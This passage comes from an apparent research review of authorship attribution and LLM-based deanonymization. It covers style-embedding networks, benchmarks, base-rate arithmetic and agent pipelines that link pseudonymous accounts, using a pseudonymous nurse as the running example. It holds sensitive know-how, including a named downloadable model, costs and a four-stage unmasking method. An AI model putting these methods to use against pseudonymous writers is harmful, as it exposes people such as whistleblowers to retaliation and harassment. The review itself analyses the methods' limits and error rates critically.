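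Agarwal and colleagues built SADIRI-V2, which uses a two-stage method borrowed from search engines. First, a retriever compares vectors to produce a shortlist of candidate texts. It works much like SADIRI but uses a language model with 12 billion parameters (adjustable weights), about 40 times as many as SADIRI. Then a reranker processes the anonymous text together with one candidate text and scores the pair, so it can compare habits in the two texts directly.

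The reranker is too slow for the whole search. One of the test runs had 119 anonymous texts and 34,370 candidates. The retriever processes each text once, or 34,489 in total, but the reranker would have to process every pair of anonymous text and candidate, or about 4.1 million. Agarwal and colleagues therefore gave the reranker only the first 100 candidates for each anonymous text, or 11,900 pairs. On average over the test runs, the retriever put a text by the right author in the first 100 in 85% of searches but in the first eight in only 42%, so reordering the first 100 could raise the second figure to as much as 85%.

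Search engineers usually train a reranker on the wrong answers that the retriever ranked highest, which are the ones most like the query. In authorship search, this makes the results worse. In the HIATUS example, the query might be the curtain tie-back instructions and the right answer the earthquake report. If all the wrong answers are about rugs and cushions, the reranker can find the right one by choosing whatever is least like the query. It then learns to prefer texts on a different subject and learns nothing about style. Adding a reranker trained this way lowered success at 8 from 42% to 35%.

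The solution was to add wrong answers that resemble the right one, such as news reports by other people. These are as far from crafts as the right answer is, so the model can no longer use that distance to pick it out. Agarwal and colleagues used twelve wrong answers per query, with four close to the query, four close to the right answer and four chosen at random. With this mixture, success at 8 rose to 48%.

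Reading two texts together can be less accurate than comparing their vectors. Kirby trained the same language models both ways on fan fiction, and comparing vectors was clearly more accurate, at 89% against 79% for one widely used model. Kirby's joint models were trained with only one randomly chosen wrong match for each text, while SADIRI-V2's reranker had twelve carefully chosen ones. That may explain much of the disagreement, though the tasks also differed, since Kirby tested verification and SADIRI-V2's reranker reorders a shortlist.

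Building this system did not require a large company's resources. Agarwal and colleagues trained the retriever in about 15 hours and the reranker in about 60, using four graphics cards for each. The retriever's training data, nearly 400,000 documents labelled by author, came from public websites and other published text.

### One network for many languages

Until recently, people who wrote in a language other than English had some protection from being identified, because most available training data covered only a few hundred authors per language. Kim and colleagues reduced that protection by training a single network on texts by more than 4.5 million authors in 36 languages.

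Kim and colleagues filled each batch with texts in one language. In a mixed batch, a Georgian text might have mostly Polish and Japanese rivals, which the network can reject by language alone, and such easy rivals add almost nothing to the loss. With single-language batches, recall at 8 rose from 50% to 56% for languages in the training data and from 33% to 39% for other languages. Their way of hiding content words also works in languages that have no grammar tool, because it relies only on which tokens are common.

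The shared network did better than single-language networks in 21 of the 22 non-English languages, all except Japanese. Recall at 8 rose by about 5 percentage points on average, and by more than 15 in Kazakh and Georgian, which had little data. What the network learns from one language evidently helps it in others. It also did better than an English-only network on Telugu texts, although the training data included no language from Telugu's family.

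All the non-English text came from Wikipedia, including its discussion pages, so the results may not carry over to blogs or private messages. Every author in the data wrote in only one language, so Kim and colleagues did not test whether the network could link someone's pseudonymous posts in Russian to signed articles in English. On *AuthBench* (2026), a benchmark in ten languages with about 21,800 candidate texts, the best neural network put a text by the right author among its first five results in only 26% of searches.

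### Why it works on people outside the training data

The simplest way to train a network on authorship is to give it one output for each known author, but such a network has no output for anyone else. Contrastive training, which LUAR uses, doesn't require the network to name the author. Each batch contains texts by a new set of people, and the network has to find which two are by the same person. Kirby describes this as solving many small attribution problems. Knowing one Reddit user's quirks doesn't help in a batch without that user, so over thousands of batches, training favours measuring habits that differ between people in general.

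Learning each author separately may not work when there are many authors. Kirby tried two methods that store a reference vector for every author in the training data. With 238,815 authors and standard settings, both did no better than chance at deciding whether two texts had the same author, while contrastive training reached 75%.

The network also has much of what it needs before authorship training begins. Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues found that simple style features, such as word length, punctuation density and the frequency of function words, could be read from a language model's internal numbers about equally well in an ordinary model and in models trained on authorship. The training seems mainly to change how the network uses these features, and it can learn that from other people's texts.

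Training on more authors, and on more varied ones, helps a network recognise authors in other kinds of writing. When Rivera Soto and colleagues trained LUAR on writing by a million Reddit users, it found the right fan-fiction author among its first eight results 42% of the time, compared with 37% after training on 100,000. Training on 500,000 Amazon reviewers instead of 100,000 hardly helped. The researchers think the results differ because Reddit users write about a wider range of subjects, so the network can rely less on subject to tell them apart.

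Huertas-Tato, Martín and colleagues (2022), in *PART*, describe the outcome of training as a continuum of writing styles in which every text is a point. The network can therefore also place texts by authors it did not see in training. It picked the right author out of 250 in 72% of cases without training on that set of candidates.

Staying out of the training data therefore doesn't protect the nurse. An attacker needs only the blog, the signed articles and a trained network. The LUAR network that did best at finding authors in the 2026 comparison is free to download as *rrivera1849/LUAR-CRUD* from Hugging Face, a website where researchers share AI models. It was trained on data from five million Reddit users and has 82.5 million parameters, few enough to run on an ordinary laptop. Once an attacker has vectors for a million accounts, comparing the nurse's blog with all of them takes about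 500 million multiplications, which the laptop can do in roughly a second.

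## How far a match between two texts can be trusted

A match between the nurse's blog and a signed article is stronger evidence that the same person wrote both when the vectors reflect style rather than subject, when they are computed from more text, and when fewer other people could have matched by chance.

### Style or subject

A network that measured only writing style would lose little accuracy when moved from one kind of text to another. Rivera Soto and colleagues tested this in 2021 by training LUAR on one source and having it find authors in another. The table gives recall at 8 as a percentage.

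| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on Amazon reviews | Tested on fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 65.6 | 68.9 | 41.6 |
| Amazon reviews | 23.7 | 82.5 | 36.4 |
| Fan fiction | 12.1 | 28.9 | 50.9 |

The network trained on Reddit did fairly well on Amazon reviews, but the one trained on Amazon reviews did badly on Reddit. The team concluded that such networks are "not universal" and suspected that reviewers' subjects were part of the reason. A simple count of shared words, which mostly reflects subject, identified 32% of Amazon reviewers but only 10% of Reddit users. If reviewers are that easy to recognise by what they buy, a network trained on their reviews may learn less about other features of their writing. The test was also easier than the nurse's case in one respect, because both texts by each author came from the same site. It never required linking a person's reviews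 to their Reddit comments.

Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023) tested what the vectors measure in *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* They removed subject matter from LUAR's training texts by blanking out every noun, main verb, adjective and adverb, which together made up nearly half of all words. Networks trained on these texts were usually only slightly worse at finding authors in complete texts, and blanking out only the nouns made almost no difference. Kim and colleagues later saw a much larger loss when they kept only function words, so the result may depend on the data.

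Wang and colleagues then used an automatic paraphraser to remove style from the test texts. They measured the effect by mean reciprocal rank, which gives each search 1 point if the right author comes first, ½ for second place and ⅒ for tenth, then averages the points. On Reddit, paraphrasing cut LUAR's score from 0.263 to 0.026. SBERT, the network for comparing meanings that LUAR starts from, fell from 0.043 to the same 0.026. Nearly all of LUAR's advantage over SBERT on Reddit therefore came from something that paraphrasing removes.

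The paraphraser dated from 2020 and sometimes garbled the meaning, which could also have lowered the scores. The team therefore discarded the worse half of the paraphrases, and found almost no relation between how much meaning a paraphrase kept and how far the right author dropped in the ranking. LUAR kept more of its score on fan fiction (0.139, down from 0.325), perhaps because authors return to the same characters and settings. Wang and colleagues think the vectors mostly reflect style but also some subject matter.

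Phone calls allow a stricter test, because both people on a call discuss the same things. Aggazzotti, Andrews and Smith (2023), in *Can Authorship Attribution Models Distinguish Speakers in Speech Transcripts?*, tested whether LUAR could identify transcripts from the same speaker, using ten-minute calls between strangers who had been given a topic. When topic was not controlled, LUAR's ROC-AUC was between 0.71 and 0.84, depending on how the transcribers had handled punctuation and other details. The team then took every same-speaker pair from calls on different topics and every different-speaker pair from a single call. LUAR's score fell to between 0.47 and 0.55, about as good as random guessing.

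The subject of a call was now misleading evidence of who was speaking. Two people on one call had about 20% of their nouns in common, while one person's two calls had only 11% in common. SBERT, which depends on meaning, scored as low as 0.17, far worse than guessing. LUAR may have stayed near 0.5 because it also measured some style, which roughly cancelled the misleading evidence from subject. Transcripts also lack the speaker's own spelling and punctuation, which help to identify a blogger.

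An attacker may be willing to use a text's subject as evidence of who wrote it, and this helps a lot in academic writing. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* includes a test in which a chat model had to name an author of each of 34 recent papers on language technology. It succeeded for 12% of the papers when given five keywords, 53% when given the title and abstract, and 76% when given the full text. In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026), a program for recognising authors' styles was right 53% of the time on abstracts, and 31% of the time when the abstracts kept their subject but not their author's style.

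Subject also produces false matches, and these are especially convincing. If a pseudonymous text is about patient safety and the network relies partly on subject, the innocent people it ranks highest will tend to be others who write about patient safety. An employer who sees a colleague with the right interests in the results may take those interests as independent evidence, although the network has already used them in its ranking.

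In the HIATUS tests, the two texts by one author must differ in both genre and subject, which removes this help. Agarwal and colleagues report success at 8 on two collections, one of long texts (median 581 words) and one of medium-length texts (median 206 words).

| Method | Long texts | Medium texts |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SBERT | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| LUAR | 7.2% | 18.2% |
| SADIRI | 26.0% | 34.0% |
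| SADIRI-V2 | 48.3% | 68.4% |

SADIRI-V2 is the best evidence so far that a program can link two texts by style when their subject doesn't help. Methods that compare words or meanings fail almost completely, so it must be using something else, and it gained 22 and 34 percentage points over its predecessor. But in about half of the searches on long texts, its top eight candidates did not include the right author, who was always in the pool. The query writers also wrote their texts specially for the programme and had no reason to disguise themselves.

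LUAR's very low scores are partly due to the set-up, since LUAR reads short excerpts and works best with many posts by one person. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* also uses HIATUS texts, but divides them differently. In its tests, LUAR's recall at 8 ranged from 21% to 74% across five sources and averaged 41.8%, compared with 72.2% for the paper's own system. A success rate from one such test is therefore weak evidence of performance on another pool of authors, even when the network and the data collection have the same names.

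### Why one benchmark reports both 26% and 0.97

In *AuthBench*, the best model at verification had a ROC-AUC of 0.968, where 1 is perfect, but the best model at search put a text by the right author in its first five results only 25.8% of the time.

Much of the difference comes from the number of candidates. A ROC-AUC of 0.968 means that a random wrong pair scores higher than a random right pair 3.2% of the time. Each search had about 21,800 candidate texts, so on average about 700 wrong texts would be expected to rank above the right one. The right text's rank varies widely, from near the top in some searches to thousands of places down in others.

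A high verification score is also easier to reach than it looks, because the benchmark covers ten languages and its verification test counts any two texts by different people as a non-match, even if one is in Korean and the other in Arabic. Given each language's share of the collection, two random texts are in the same language only about 13% of the time. A program that could detect only the language of a text would correctly reject the other 87% and guess on the rest, for a ROC-AUC of about 0.87 + 0.13 ÷ 2, or 0.93. The best model scored slightly higher, at 0.968.

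This may also explain why different models did best on the two tests. The best model at search, multilingual-e5-large, scored only 0.920 at verification. Its makers designed it to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings in different languages, so it is less likely to reject a pair just because the languages differ. This matters little in a search, because the wrong texts most likely to rank high are in the author's own language anyway.

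The 47 neural models in the benchmark are general language models and networks for comparing meanings, none of them LUAR-type, and all were tested without training on authorship. The 25.8% therefore reflects only what general models can do without that training. Specialised models such as LUAR, which did better than general models in *STEB*, might score higher.

The general models' scores also varied widely with the kind of writing. The best success-at-5 score was 84% for research papers but 9% for reviews of films and other media. Researchers tend to publish on one subject for years, which helps models that compare meanings, while reviewers cover a different work each time.

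### How much text, and from where

Longer texts were much easier to match. The best success at 5 in *AuthBench* was 19% for texts of up to 10 tokens, 22% for 11 to 100 tokens, 44% for 101 to 500 and 54% for longer texts. More than half of the benchmark's texts have 100 tokens or fewer, which helps explain the low overall score.

An attacker can get a similar benefit by combining several short texts. Sawant (2026), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization*, tested how well LUAR could tell 50 bloggers apart. Its ROC-AUC rose from 0.76 with one post at a time to 0.96 with five posts combined. A comparison based on shared words scored only 0.54, so the bloggers' subjects probably explain little of LUAR's performance.

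Combining posts works because much of the variation between them is accidental. One post by the nurse may contain no semicolons because it is short, and another may have many exclamation marks because the nurse was angry. Because these accidents differ from post to post, they tend to cancel out, while the nurse's steady habits remain.

A rough calculation shows how much averaging several posts should help. Suppose the scores of same-author and different-author pairs form two bell curves of equal width. A ROC-AUC of 0.76 then means that the centres of the curves are one standard deviation apart (the standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their centre). Averaging five independent posts divides the standard deviation by √5, or about 2.2, so the centres are now 2.2 of these smaller standard deviations apart. That gives a ROC-AUC of 0.94, close to the 0.96 that Sawant measured.

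Similarity scores are easy to misread. Two sets of five posts by the same blogger had an average similarity of 0.756, while sets by different bloggers averaged 0.626. Someone who saw a score of 0.70 between the nurse's blog and a signed article might think it was high, although it is about halfway between those averages. A score can be interpreted only by comparing it with scores for other people's texts of the same kind and length.

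Sawant used only bloggers with at least 250 posts and compared each person's posts with other posts from the same blog. The nurse's attacker has to compare a blog with articles published elsewhere, which the 2012 study of 100,000 blogs found to be harder.

Collecting more text does not remove the differences between outlets, because many people have more than one settled style. In *Consistent yet Contextual*, Yadav, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied 40,000 authors from Reddit, books, mailing lists and Wikipedia. They used a program to sort each author's texts into up to seven groups, each with its own average and spread, instead of describing the author by one average vector. One group was enough for only 21% of authors, while 61% needed two to four and 18% needed five or more. Allowing for several styles made attribution clearly more accurate.

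For example, the nurse may write chatty blog posts and formal articles. An average of both would fall between the two styles and resemble neither. Combining 30 blog posts gives an accurate picture of the chatty style, but can make the mismatch with the articles look more certain. In the study, the number of styles per author stopped rising after about 20 texts, so 30 posts are probably enough to show whatever variety the blog contains.

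On Reddit, the program gave the right author an average probability of nearly 0.85 when that person had posted in only a few communities, but this fell quickly as the number of communities rose. Recognition also dropped sharply within 24 months when Yadav and colleagues described authors by their early texts and tested later ones. Texts from the later period still matched each other well, so the authors' style had changed rather than become less consistent. Changes of subject may explain part of both effects.

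Writing the blog and the articles in different styles, and several years apart, therefore gives the nurse some protection. For the same reason, an employer who finds little similarity between a suspect's old reports and a new blog has only weak evidence that someone else wrote the blog.

Adding more text from a single occasion eventually helps less. Aggazzotti and colleagues found that accuracy on the phone calls rose as the program received more of each speaker's turns, but most of the gain came in the first 75 turns. Posts written on different days and in different moods are likely to show more of a person's habits than one very long post.

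### How many innocent people also match

Suppose that an attacker compares the nurse's blog with signed writing by 20,001 people, one of whom is the nurse, and has no other clues. The program has an equal error rate of 7.6%, the best figure in *AuthBench*. It has a 92.4% chance of flagging the nurse, but it also flags 7.6% of the 20,000 innocent people, or about 1,520. The probability that a flagged person wrote the blog is

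0.924 ÷ (0.924 + 1,520) ≈ 0.0006

or about 0.06%. For every 1,600 or so people the program flags, only one will be the author.

The match is still evidence. The program flags 92.4% of true authors and 7.6% of other people, so a match multiplies the odds that a person is the author by about 12. If those odds were very small before the match, they are still small after it. On the employer's shortlist of 25 staff, a person flagged by the same program would have about a 34% chance of being the author. The chance is higher there because fewer people could have produced a match by accident.

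For the flag to mean much in the larger search, the false-match rate would have to be thousands of times lower. If h is the chance of flagging the true author, N the number of innocent candidates and p the probability the attacker wants, the highest acceptable false-match rate is

f = h × (1 − p) ÷ (p × N)

With h at 0.924 and N at 20,000, this gives:

| Probability that a flagged person is the author | Highest false-match rate |
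|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 21,600 |
| 90% | 1 in 195,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 2.1 million |

If the scores again form two bell curves of equal width, a threshold high enough to wrongly match only one person in 20,000 would identify the nurse only about 15% of the time. The search would then most likely return either no match or one wrong name. Real scores don't follow these curves exactly, particularly at the extremes, so the 15% is a rough estimate.

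It is also hard to confirm that a program has reached a false-match rate of 1 in 195,000. To be 95% confident of it, a tester would need nearly 600,000 independent comparisons without a false match. Those comparisons would also have to resemble the ones made in real use, because a program that hardly ever confuses a nurse's writing with a film reviewer's may still often confuse the writing of two nurses.

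The 7.6% error rate is probably too low for this example. It comes from a test in which most wrong pairs mixed two languages, while the nurse and the 20,000 others all write in English. If every false match in that test involved two texts in the same language, the error rate for same-language wrong pairs would be about 58%. The true rate may well be lower, but it cannot be calculated from the overall error rate alone.

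The calculation also assumes that the nurse is in the attacker's pool. Suppose a program flags one innocent person in 195,000, so that a match has a 90% chance of being correct. If there is only a 50% chance that the pool includes the nurse, that figure falls to about 82%. A second program doesn't necessarily add much confidence, because if both rely on the same British spellings or the same interest in patient safety, they will tend to flag the same innocent people.

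### The argument from 29 bits

The evidence so far suggests that searching a large group of writers by style alone is unreliable. In *Pseudpocalypse*, the pseudonymous blogger dynomight (2026) argues that this will change, because writing contains far more information than it takes to identify the writer. Dynomight measures this information in bits. One bit is the answer to a question that divides a population in half, such as which of two equally common spellings a person prefers.

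Each further bit of information halves the number of people who still fit. The English-speaking countries dynomight considers have roughly 490 million people in total, and 29 bits narrow that to about one, because 2²⁹ is about 537 million. A pool of 20,000 needs a little over 14 bits.

Suppose that every writer has a fixed string of such preferences and that each post reveals a few of them. The nurse's articles have revealed the whole string, and the blog has so far revealed K bits, all of which match. If N other people have random strings, the probability that none of them matches on all K bits is

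(1 − 2⁻ᴷ)ᴺ

In a population of 490 million, 20 matching bits would leave about 470 other people who also fit. The chance that nobody else fits is only 40% at 29 bits, 89% at 32 bits and 99% at 36. Identification therefore begins to be possible at 29 bits, but an attacker who wants to be sure needs several more.

To estimate how much writing reveals, dynomight lists traits that a reader might guess from a text. Facts such as age, region and occupation contribute 17.2 bits, personality 39.0 and writing habits 50.0, for a total of 106.2. The figure for writing habits simply counts one bit for each habit on a list. dynomight then assumes that 4,500 words reveal 60% of the information about facts, 70% of that about personality and 80% of that about habits, and calculates that a writer has revealed 29 bits after 1,071 words, far fewer than the 18,000 in the nurse's blog.

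dynomight openly calls many of these numbers made up and defends only the broad conclusion. It does withstand some error. If every kind of writing contained only half as much information, the same calculation would give about 2,700 words, still far less than the blog. But at a quarter, the total would be under 27 bits, and no amount of writing would be enough to single out one person in 490 million.

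An overestimate of that size is possible because traits tend to occur together. Suppose half of all writers use "colour" and half "color", and likewise for "centre" and "center". Each choice alone gives one bit of information. But if 95% of writers who use one British spelling also use the other, the second choice adds only 0.29 bits. dynomight reduces the totals to allow for such correlations, but worries about this step more than any other. The formula tends to leave the totals too high, and it doesn't account for correlations between the three groups, such as the one between perfectionism and careful spelling.

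Programs also misread traits. If a program reads each one-bit trait correctly 90% of the time, each reading provides only 0.53 bits, so collecting 29 bits takes about 55 independent traits. At 80% accuracy, it takes about 104. Random mistakes like these only delay identification, because the program can check the same trait again in more text.

Habits that change with the setting are a more serious problem for the argument. If the nurse writes "can't" on the blog and "cannot" in articles, every new post adds evidence of a difference that has nothing to do with who the author is. The simple model assumes that everyone has one string, but most of the writers studied by Yadav and colleagues had several styles, which changed over time. An attacker could in principle learn which differences are normal for one person, as the HIATUS systems are meant to do, but would lose some of the 106 bits.

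The mathematics gives a firmer result in one direction than in the other. Using Fano's inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, dynomight shows that an attacker who must pick one person out of N succeeds, on average, at most this often:

(information in the text, in bits, + 1) ÷ log₂ N

For 490 million people, log₂ N is 28.9. A text with 10 bits of information about its author's style therefore allows a success rate of at most 38%, however good the program. But a high average amount of information does not guarantee a high success rate. If one text in ten contained 300 bits and the others none, the average would be 30 bits, but the attacker would learn nothing from nine texts out of ten.

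To prove that identification is possible, dynomight has to assume that the amount of information doesn't vary too much from one text to the next. As in the search among 20,000 people, the attacker must also keep the false-match rate for each person to about the total acceptable risk divided by the number of candidates. For a 1% risk of any false match among 490 million people, that rate is one in 49 billion, which takes more than 35 bits of information to reach.

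Programs may not be able to extract this much information. A flag from a program with an equal error rate of 7.6% multiplies the odds by 12, which is only 3.6 bits. In reply, dynomight says that researchers have never spent as much on authorship as companies spend on chat models, and that published work typically deals with about 50 authors. The second point understates the scale of the research, since researchers tested 100,000 blogs in 2012 and now routinely search tens of thousands of authors.

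Larger language models have been better at matching texts by the same author in at least one study. When Agarwal and colleagues trained their retriever on versions of one model ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, success at 8 (how often a correct match appears in the top eight results) rose from 28% to 36% on long texts and from 31% to 52% on medium ones. It rose again with a different model of 12 billion parameters, the largest they trained. Nobody has shown where this improvement stops, or that it would continue until a program could search a whole country for an author.

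The argument is weakest against a writer who changes style on purpose. A program can change 50 habits at once, which a person cannot easily do. Dynomight expects careful rewriting to work fairly well because writers have only a limited surplus of identifying information to hide. The Reddit test supports this, since paraphrasing cut LUAR's score by 90%, but LUAR had not been trained on paraphrased text.

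Rewriting the style of a text leaves its facts in place, and these can reveal far more about who wrote it than punctuation does. If a pseudonymous nurse mentions working at a hospital with 500 staff, that detail narrows 490 million possible writers to 500, which gives an attacker about 20 bits of information. The attacker then needs only nine more bits to identify the nurse.

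## How language models link accounts by facts and style together

Even if a program rewrote all the nurse's posts, they would still mention night shifts in intensive care, training in Ireland and beekeeping as a hobby. Of the hospital's 500 staff, the first fact might fit 25 people, the first two together might fit two, and all three only the nurse. Each fact may appear in a different post, written years apart. A language model can collect such details and check them against public records in minutes, which used to take an investigator hours.

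### Identifying people without their style

Even data without prose can identify people. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents (programs that carry out a task in many steps) 1,000 anonymous histories of film ratings from Netflix. The agents also received a few ratings from one of these histories, with some scores and dates slightly changed. With two ratings, the better agent picked the right history 79% of the time, compared with 56 to 60% for a matching method that experts designed for this data. With eight, both were right at least 98% of the time.

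Ko and colleagues also tested an agent on search histories that the internet company AOL released without names in 2006. The agent could search the web but had no list of candidates. From 40 histories, it named 10 people whose identities the researchers could support with public records. The researchers had chosen histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or unusual interests, so most histories would probably be harder to link to a person.

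Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, had a language model write 822 interviews based on web pages about real people, so the interviews contained facts about each person but were in the model's style. The five best systems named the right person in 47 to 48% of them. Some systems could name people without searching the web, an ability that Iyyer (2026) studied in detail in *Frontier models need only one text*.

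These people were unusually easy to find, because they had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit and linked to the pages that supplied the facts. When Wen and Li searched for the people behind 1,250 real interviews with names removed, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. Nobody has a list of the interviewees' identities to check against, so the systems may have been right about others too.

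### A search in four stages

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) built a four-stage system that links accounts mainly by what people write about.

In the first stage, a language model extracts personal details from a person's posts. It skips posts that reveal nothing and summarises the rest in a short profile. The nurse's profile might list the job, the city, the beekeeping and a favourite football club.

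In the second stage, a network turns each profile into a vector, and a program finds the candidates whose vectors are closest. These vectors are embeddings of meaning, like SBERT's, rather than authorship embeddings, so two beekeeping nurses from the same city end up close together even if one writes in slang and the other in formal English. Similar vectors are therefore poor evidence of authorship, but comparing them is a fast way to discard most of a large pool of candidates.

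In the third stage, a language model compares the person's profile with a shortlist of 15 to 100 candidates and picks the most likely match. It can account for how rare each shared detail is and whether two profiles contradict each other, which a single similarity score doesn't show.

In the last stage, the system scores its confidence in each proposed match, and the attacker discards matches that score below a threshold. In one experiment, a model produced the scores by repeatedly comparing proposed matches two at a time and choosing the more plausible one. This scoring method works only for an attacker searching for many people at once.

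### Searching the open web

Lermen and colleagues first gave the task to agents that could search the web. They picked 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities they could check because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They then summarised each person's posts and removed names, usernames, personal web addresses and other direct identifiers, but kept details such as employers, universities and hobbies.

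The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 people, or 67%. It named the wrong person for 25 and gave no name for nearly all the rest, so its precision was 90%. Each profile cost between one and four dollars, so an employer could investigate a shortlist of 25 people for at most $100.

In two smaller groups of Reddit users, the agent's success depended heavily on what people had disclosed. It identified 13 of 25 academics, whose profiles still mentioned their research interests and institutions. It identified only 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice on a software forum. Once the researchers had removed the direct identifiers, many of those people's comments were general talk about software, with no employer or project to distinguish them.

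The test closest to the nurse's situation used interviews with scientists about how they use AI. The AI company Anthropic had published 125 of these interviews after removing some identifying details. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the 33 in which scientists discussed their past research, and it proposed names for 11 of them. The researchers judged nine names correct and rejected two because the interview contradicted what they found about the named person. The scientists had not revealed their identities anywhere, so the researchers' judgement is the only check on the nine matches.

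### Linking accounts within a fixed pool

An agent searching the open web gives one answer per person, which makes it hard to see how recall changes with precision. Lermen and colleagues therefore ran their four-stage system on three fixed pools of candidates that each contained the right answer.

| What the system linked | Searches | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
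|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | 987 | about 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% |
| Posts in a general film forum to posts in smaller ones | 9,781 | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |
| Earlier Reddit comments to later ones | 5,000 | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% |

The first experiment, like the harasser's search, starts from a known person and looks for that person's pseudonymous account. At 99% precision, the system would correctly link about 445 of the 987 people (45%) and wrongly link four or five. An older method that compared lists of attributes such as employers, cities and programming languages correctly linked 0.1% at the same precision. Searching by meaning embeddings alone linked 4.4%, so most of the improvement came from having a model examine the shortlist. In their analysis of pool size, Lermen and colleagues give a lower figure of 33% for the same number of candidates and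 precision.

A LinkedIn profile is mostly job titles, schools and dates, which leaves little style to compare with someone's forum comments. The system also worked from summaries of both accounts, so its success in this experiment must have come almost entirely from facts.

The system had much less information in the film experiment. A model reduced each person's posts to film titles, estimated ratings and dates, and nearly half the people had mentioned only one film in both places. Recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for them and 48.1% for people who had mentioned ten or more of the same films. The additional films help because very few people share the same combination of ten opinions, while thousands can share a single opinion about a popular film. The model that made the final check was also given the users' own words, so characteristic phrasing may have helped a little.

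In the third experiment, Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's history into two halves of at least 100 comments each and discarded a year of comments in between, so that the halves wouldn't discuss the same events. The model reduced each half to short labels for lasting traits such as a home town, a profession or a pet, and left out common traits of tone such as sarcasm. The labels didn't preserve the person's spelling, punctuation or function words, but the system still found two-thirds of users at 90% precision. This is the best evidence that disguising one's style does not prevent this kind of search.

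### Why the nurse would be harder to find

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can measure success only on people whose identity they know, and that those people are easier to find. Someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page has little reason to hide an employer or a home town in the comments. Splitting one account in two has a different flaw, because the halves resemble each other more than someone's public account resembles a secret one. The nurse might avoid mentioning beekeeping on the blog because colleagues know about it.

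Lermen and colleagues conclude that their recall may be too high but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to ordinary accounts. Even if it does, precision would fall. If the system searched for 987 people who were more careful and a tenth as easy to find, it would link about 45 of them correctly and still make four or five mistakes, so its precision would be about 91% instead of 99%.

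A larger pool of candidates also makes the search harder, but only gradually. In the LinkedIn experiment, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. Each tenfold increase lowered recall by about nine percentage points. If that continued, recall would be about 45% with a million candidates. The equivalent estimate for the Reddit comments is 35%, though the researchers warn that it has a large margin of error.

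The harder problem for an attacker is that many people have no second account in the pool. Let π be the share of searches for which a match exists. T is the share of those in which the system finds it, and W the share in which it picks someone else. F is the share of searches without a match in which the system names somebody anyway. Then

precision = πT ÷ (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

A system with T at 40%, W at 2% and F at 4% has a precision of 95% if every search has a match. Precision drops to 51% if one search in ten has a match, and to 9% if one in a hundred does. The attacker can raise the threshold to compensate, but usually doesn't know π and so cannot tell how high to set it.

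Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one search in 10,000 had a match, their system would still find at least 9% of findable people at 90% precision. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because that precision requires the system to give a wrong name in only about one in a million searches without a match, and the test included only 5,000 people without one. A single wrong name among them would have cut the estimated precision to about 4%. There were none, but that result is compatible with a true error rate as high as one in 1,700, at which precision would be under 2%. The researchers note that the estimate varies a lot when matches are this rare.

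### Tournaments between anonymous texts

Other systems use a language model to compare the writing itself. In *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) looked for other texts by the author of an anonymous text. A language model can't compare tens of thousands of texts at once, so they had it choose the two most likely matches from each group of ten. They then put the chosen texts into new groups of ten and repeated the process until at most 20 remained. Starting from 2,000 texts, this takes three rounds and about 250 comparisons. The researchers ran the tournament five times with different groupings, so that one bad decision would not eliminate the right text, and gave texts more points for surviving the later rounds.

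The researchers tested the method on 147,367 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a large AI conference. Since only reviewers know which reviews they wrote, nine volunteers supplied 25 reviews and checked the results. Another review by the same person appeared in the first five results in 28% of cases and in the first 20 in 44%. Random guessing would succeed about 0.03% and 0.13% of the time. But the 28% represents only seven of 25 reviews, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 48%.

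The system did better on smaller and more familiar collections.

| Texts | Authors | Number of texts | Success at 5 | Success at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog posts | 1,500 | 15,000 | 74% | 94% |
| Company emails | 174 | 8,700 | 74% | 88% |
| Research papers | 1,500 | about 24,000 | 66% | 92% |

Each blogger had nine other posts in the pool and each email writer had 49 other emails, so the system had many chances to be right. For papers, the system only had to find another paper by any one of the co-authors.

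Zhang and Zhang told the model to compare style, but they did not prevent it from using the subject. A conference sends people papers in their own field, so two reviews by one person often discuss similar methods. Before the tournament, a network that compares the meaning of sentences had also narrowed the reviews to the 2,000 most similar, which would favour reviews on the same subject. Bloggers keep writing about their families and hobbies, and an email's sign-off may contain the writer's name. These results show that a language model can find texts by the same author, but they give little idea of how well it would do if the nurse wrote about hospitals under one name and cycling under the other.

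### Measured style in news articles

*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) presents SALA, a method that gives a language model measurements of style, such as average sentence length, vocabulary size and amount of punctuation, along with a description of the style. The model then judges whether two sets of these results indicate the same author.

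SALA was tested on news articles. In the easier task, the attacker suspects one journalist and has 500 articles by that person. Half the test articles were by the suspect and half by others. SALA's F1, which combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1, was 0.827. It fell to 0.595 with three suspects and 0.363 with ten. With one suspect but only ten known articles, it was 0.674.

Style clearly mattered for these articles. Comparing their meaning scored 0.500, about as good as guessing, while SALA scored 0.728 using only measures of vocabulary and word length. Some of SALA's advantage may come from the newspaper rather than the journalist, because editors set the house style and the length of articles, and several of the features are simple counts that rise with length.

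Naming an article's author without being given a suspect was harder. When the agent had to find candidates on the web, it identified no authors correctly. With a prepared database of journalists and their articles, it named the right author first in 7.8% of cases and among its first three guesses in 15.6%. The database came from a collection with more than 13,000 named authors, but Zhang and Zhang do not say exactly how large the database was.

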